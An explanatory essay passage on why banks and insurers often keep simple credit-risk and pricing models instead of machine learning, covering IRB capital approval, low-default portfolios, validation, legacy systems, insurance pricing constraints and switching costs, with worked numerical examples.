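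Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank may use its own models for capital if its supervisor approves them. One of their outputs is the probability of default, which also enters the standard formula for expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost × amount owed

For a €100,000 loan with a 2 percent chance of default and a 40 percent loss if the borrower defaults, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × 100,000 = €800. The capital requirement covers losses beyond the expected loss and generally rises with the probability of default.

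Banks usually estimate the probability that a borrower will default in two steps. They first use a model to rank borrowers and sort them into grades, a step called risk differentiation. They then assign each grade a probability based on its past default rate. If 100 of the 5,000 borrowers in a grade defaulted in a typical year, the grade's probability is 2 percent. An opaque model can do the ranking while the second step remains simple arithmetic. According to the EBA's *Follow up report on machine learning for IRB models* (2023), institutions mainly use or plan to use machine learning for the ranking step.

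The financial incentive to use better models looks large. Schwartz and colleagues cite research suggesting that machine learning could reduce capital requirements by 12.4 to 17 percent. For a bank whose portfolio requires €500 million of capital, that would free €62 million to €85 million. But the bank can't free that capital until its supervisor approves the new model.

When the EBA consulted the industry about machine learning, the French Banking Federation (FBF) replied that its members did not use sophisticated models for capital. FBF's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* cites difficulties with interpretability and implementation, as well as doubt about whether regulators would accept such models. One member was considering a random forest for a task on which both logistic regression and a decision tree had performed poorly.

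A second reply, also titled *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, gives a different reason. Many loan portfolios are large and very homogeneous, and regression already predicts default extremely well in them. If so, banks with such portfolios would gain little from a complex model even if regulators welcomed it. This claim is hard to reconcile with the projected capital savings, though those could come from other portfolios.

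Banks have been more willing to use complex models in lending decisions, but they often keep the old ones too. The ECB found that most banks in its workshops ran AI alongside existing scoring tools, at least at first, partly for more assurance about explainability. The banks mostly limited automated decisions to small retail loans. None used generative AI for credit scoring, and the reasons they gave were development time, cost and trustworthiness.

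Opaque models can also help developers build transparent ones. A third reply to the EBA, again titled *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, mentions using machine learning to select features, detect interactions and challenge the results of traditional models. Schwartz and colleagues tested a version of this on data from Lending Club, an American online lender:

1. They trained XGBoost on all the features, both as a benchmark and as a guide to which features matter.
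2. They ranked the features by their Shapley values and kept the top ten, 88.5 percent fewer than before.
3. They trained transparent models on those ten features.
4. They proposed refining the result by checking correlations and interactions and asking experts.

The two transparent models, an EBM and a penalized logistic tree regression, performed about as well as XGBoost. The latter uses very small trees to create yes-or-no features for a logistic regression. With the loan data from earlier, one such feature could be "fewer than two missed payments and a debt ratio above 0.4". The regression then gives that combination its own weight, which an ordinary linear model can't do.

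This procedure uses Shapley values only to choose features. If they rank a useless feature too highly, the model may be slightly worse, but no applicant receives a false reason for a rejection.

### Small samples and new conditions

Some portfolios, such as loans to large companies, contain very few defaults. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed lenders about these portfolios, and its *Regulatory Update* reports that only 6 percent of firms used machine learning for them. The alternatives include expert judgment, external data and the Pluto–Tasche method, which estimates a cautious upper limit for the probability of default.

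Suppose a bank has lent to 100 similar companies and none has defaulted. If each had a probability p of defaulting independently, the chance of seeing no defaults would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The bank looks for the p at which this chance falls to 10 percent:

p = 1 − 0.10^(1/100) ≈ 0.023

It can then use 2.3 percent as an upper limit with 90 percent confidence. Boosted trees would not help here, because data without defaults contain no pattern that separates defaulters from other borrowers.

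When a dataset contains only a few dozen defaults, a simple model is still attractive because it has fewer parameters to estimate. Pretrained tabular models weaken this argument because their developers designed the early versions specifically for small datasets.

Linear models also behave predictably outside the range of their training data. Suppose a lender trained its models while interest rates were between 0 and 2 percent, and rates then rise to 5 percent. If each percentage point adds 0.3 to the log-odds of default, a logistic regression multiplies the odds by e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 as rates rise from 2 to 5 percent. A tree whose highest interest-rate threshold is 1.8 percent gives the same prediction at both rates. The logistic regression may be wrong too, but anyone who reads the weight can tell how its prediction will change. Decision trees share this weakness with boosted trees, so predictable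 extrapolation can't explain why people use them.

Not all transparent models are stable when their training data changes. If the features are not strongly correlated, a logistic regression usually changes little when the developer adds a few hundred training cases. A single decision tree can change completely, because a different first split alters everything below it. Random forests are much less prone to this.

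### Checking, repairing and installing a model

A validator of the three-feature loan regression has only four numbers to check, three weights and an intercept, and can spot a weight with the wrong sign, like the one for asthma in the pneumonia study. A boosted model of 1,000 trees with eight leaves each has 8,000 leaf values, so its validator has to rely mainly on tests.

This advantage shrinks as a regression gains more features and interactions. Both kinds of model also need testing, since a model with sensible weights can still predict badly. Firms often use simple models in these tests. The Bank of England reports that in 63 percent of the detailed cases in the 2022 UK survey, firms compared the results of machine learning with those of a model that didn't use it. A regression can therefore stay in use as a benchmark after boosted trees have replaced it for making decisions.

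Old computer systems are another obstacle. Firms in that survey ranked them as the greatest constraint on machine learning, followed by the difficulty of fitting it into business processes. A scorecard is easy to install because it is only a table of points. A program can also convert boosted trees into ordinary code, so replacing a scorecard is mostly a one-time expense, though possibly a large one.

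Some medical scores have to be simple enough to calculate by hand. A nurse can calculate NEWS2 at the bedside without a computer, which is useful during a power cut or in a poorly equipped hospital. But QRISK3 is a regression that is too long to calculate by hand, so ease of hand calculation can't be the only reason medicine uses simple models. Where software already calculates the score, an opaque model would be no harder for the doctor to use.

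Insurers have additional requirements. A typical pricing model multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. With a base of £400 and factors of 1.5 for a driver under 25, 1.2 for living in a city and 0.9 for parking in a garage, the premium is

400 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = £648

If the driver moves to the countryside, the premium falls to £540. Staff can explain the change over the phone, and an actuary can adjust the city factor without retraining the rest of the model.

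Laub and colleagues list smoothness and monotonicity among the practical requirements for an insurance pricing model. A price that jumps up at age 31 and down again at 32 would be hard to justify to customers, even if it matched past claims. A generalized linear model avoids such jumps if the actuary enters age as a linear term or in a few broad groups. Boosted trees can produce them, although developers can force the effect of a variable to only rise or only fall.

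The same requirements can be built into a more flexible model. Laub and colleagues trained a small neural network for each feature and selected pair, then added up the results. Training minimizes

prediction error + ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + …

where each P measures how badly the model violates one requirement, and each ω sets how much that violation counts. The model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their comparisons on artificial and real insurance data, and people can still plot each of its effects. Insurers who need smooth, readable prices could therefore use additive models instead of linear ones. Habit may be part of the reason that many don't.

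### Habit and the cost of switching

Organizations may keep old models because their staff know them, because replacing them is expensive, or because managers don't want to abandon something they paid for. Only the last is a sunk-cost error. Suppose a bank spent €4 million on its current model, and a replacement would cost €3 million including approval and last five years. If the new model saves €0.8 million a year, it will save €4 million in total, so the bank should switch regardless of what it spent on the old one. If it saves €0.5 million a year, the total is only €2.5 million, and the bank should keep the old model even though the new one predicts better.

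Switching is especially slow for capital models because they need approval. In Grant Thornton's *Exploring internal ratings based models survey*, 78 percent of banks with approved models said that getting from development to approval had taken more than 18 months. Two thirds of respondents favoured advanced techniques for specific uses, so hostility to new methods doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

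Surveys that ask firms why they use regression are weak evidence about habit, because few managers would give a regulator that reason. Banks that answer a regulator's consultation also have an interest in blaming unclear rules. The 2022 UK survey gives some reason to doubt that explanation, since 53 percent of firms said that financial regulation didn't constrain their use of machine learning, and only 5 percent called it a large constraint. But the question covered all business areas, and the answer could be different for capital models alone.

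Comparing what firms do would be more informative. New lenders have no old systems to replace, so if they also choose regression, inertia is not the reason. In the 2022 survey, non-bank lenders considered 42 percent of their machine learning applications critical to the business, compared with 12 percent for banks. Inertia could explain this, since many non-bank lenders are younger, but so could supervision, since they don't face the same capital rules. Only five non-bank lenders in the survey used machine learning, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

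A comparison within one bank holds more factors constant. The ECB's workshops show banks using tree-based models for fraud detection and credit scoring, while the replies to the EBA suggest that banks have largely avoided complex models to calculate capital requirements. Approval rules could explain this difference, as could separate teams with different habits, but a general lack of skill or willingness can't easily explain it.

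Researchers could also look at what banks do when they have to rebuild a model anyway. Both a new regression and a new set of boosted trees would then need development and approval, so switching would add much less extra work. A bank that tests both and chooses regression because boosted trees improve the results too little has a good reason, while one that never tests an alternative is more likely to be acting out of habit.

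SR 26-2 offers another opportunity to test why American banks stayed with simple models. If supervision kept them there, their use of complex models should grow faster after April 2026 than that of similar banks elsewhere, and faster in the areas the guidance covers than in others. If old systems were the main obstacle, the new guidance should make little difference until banks replace those systems.
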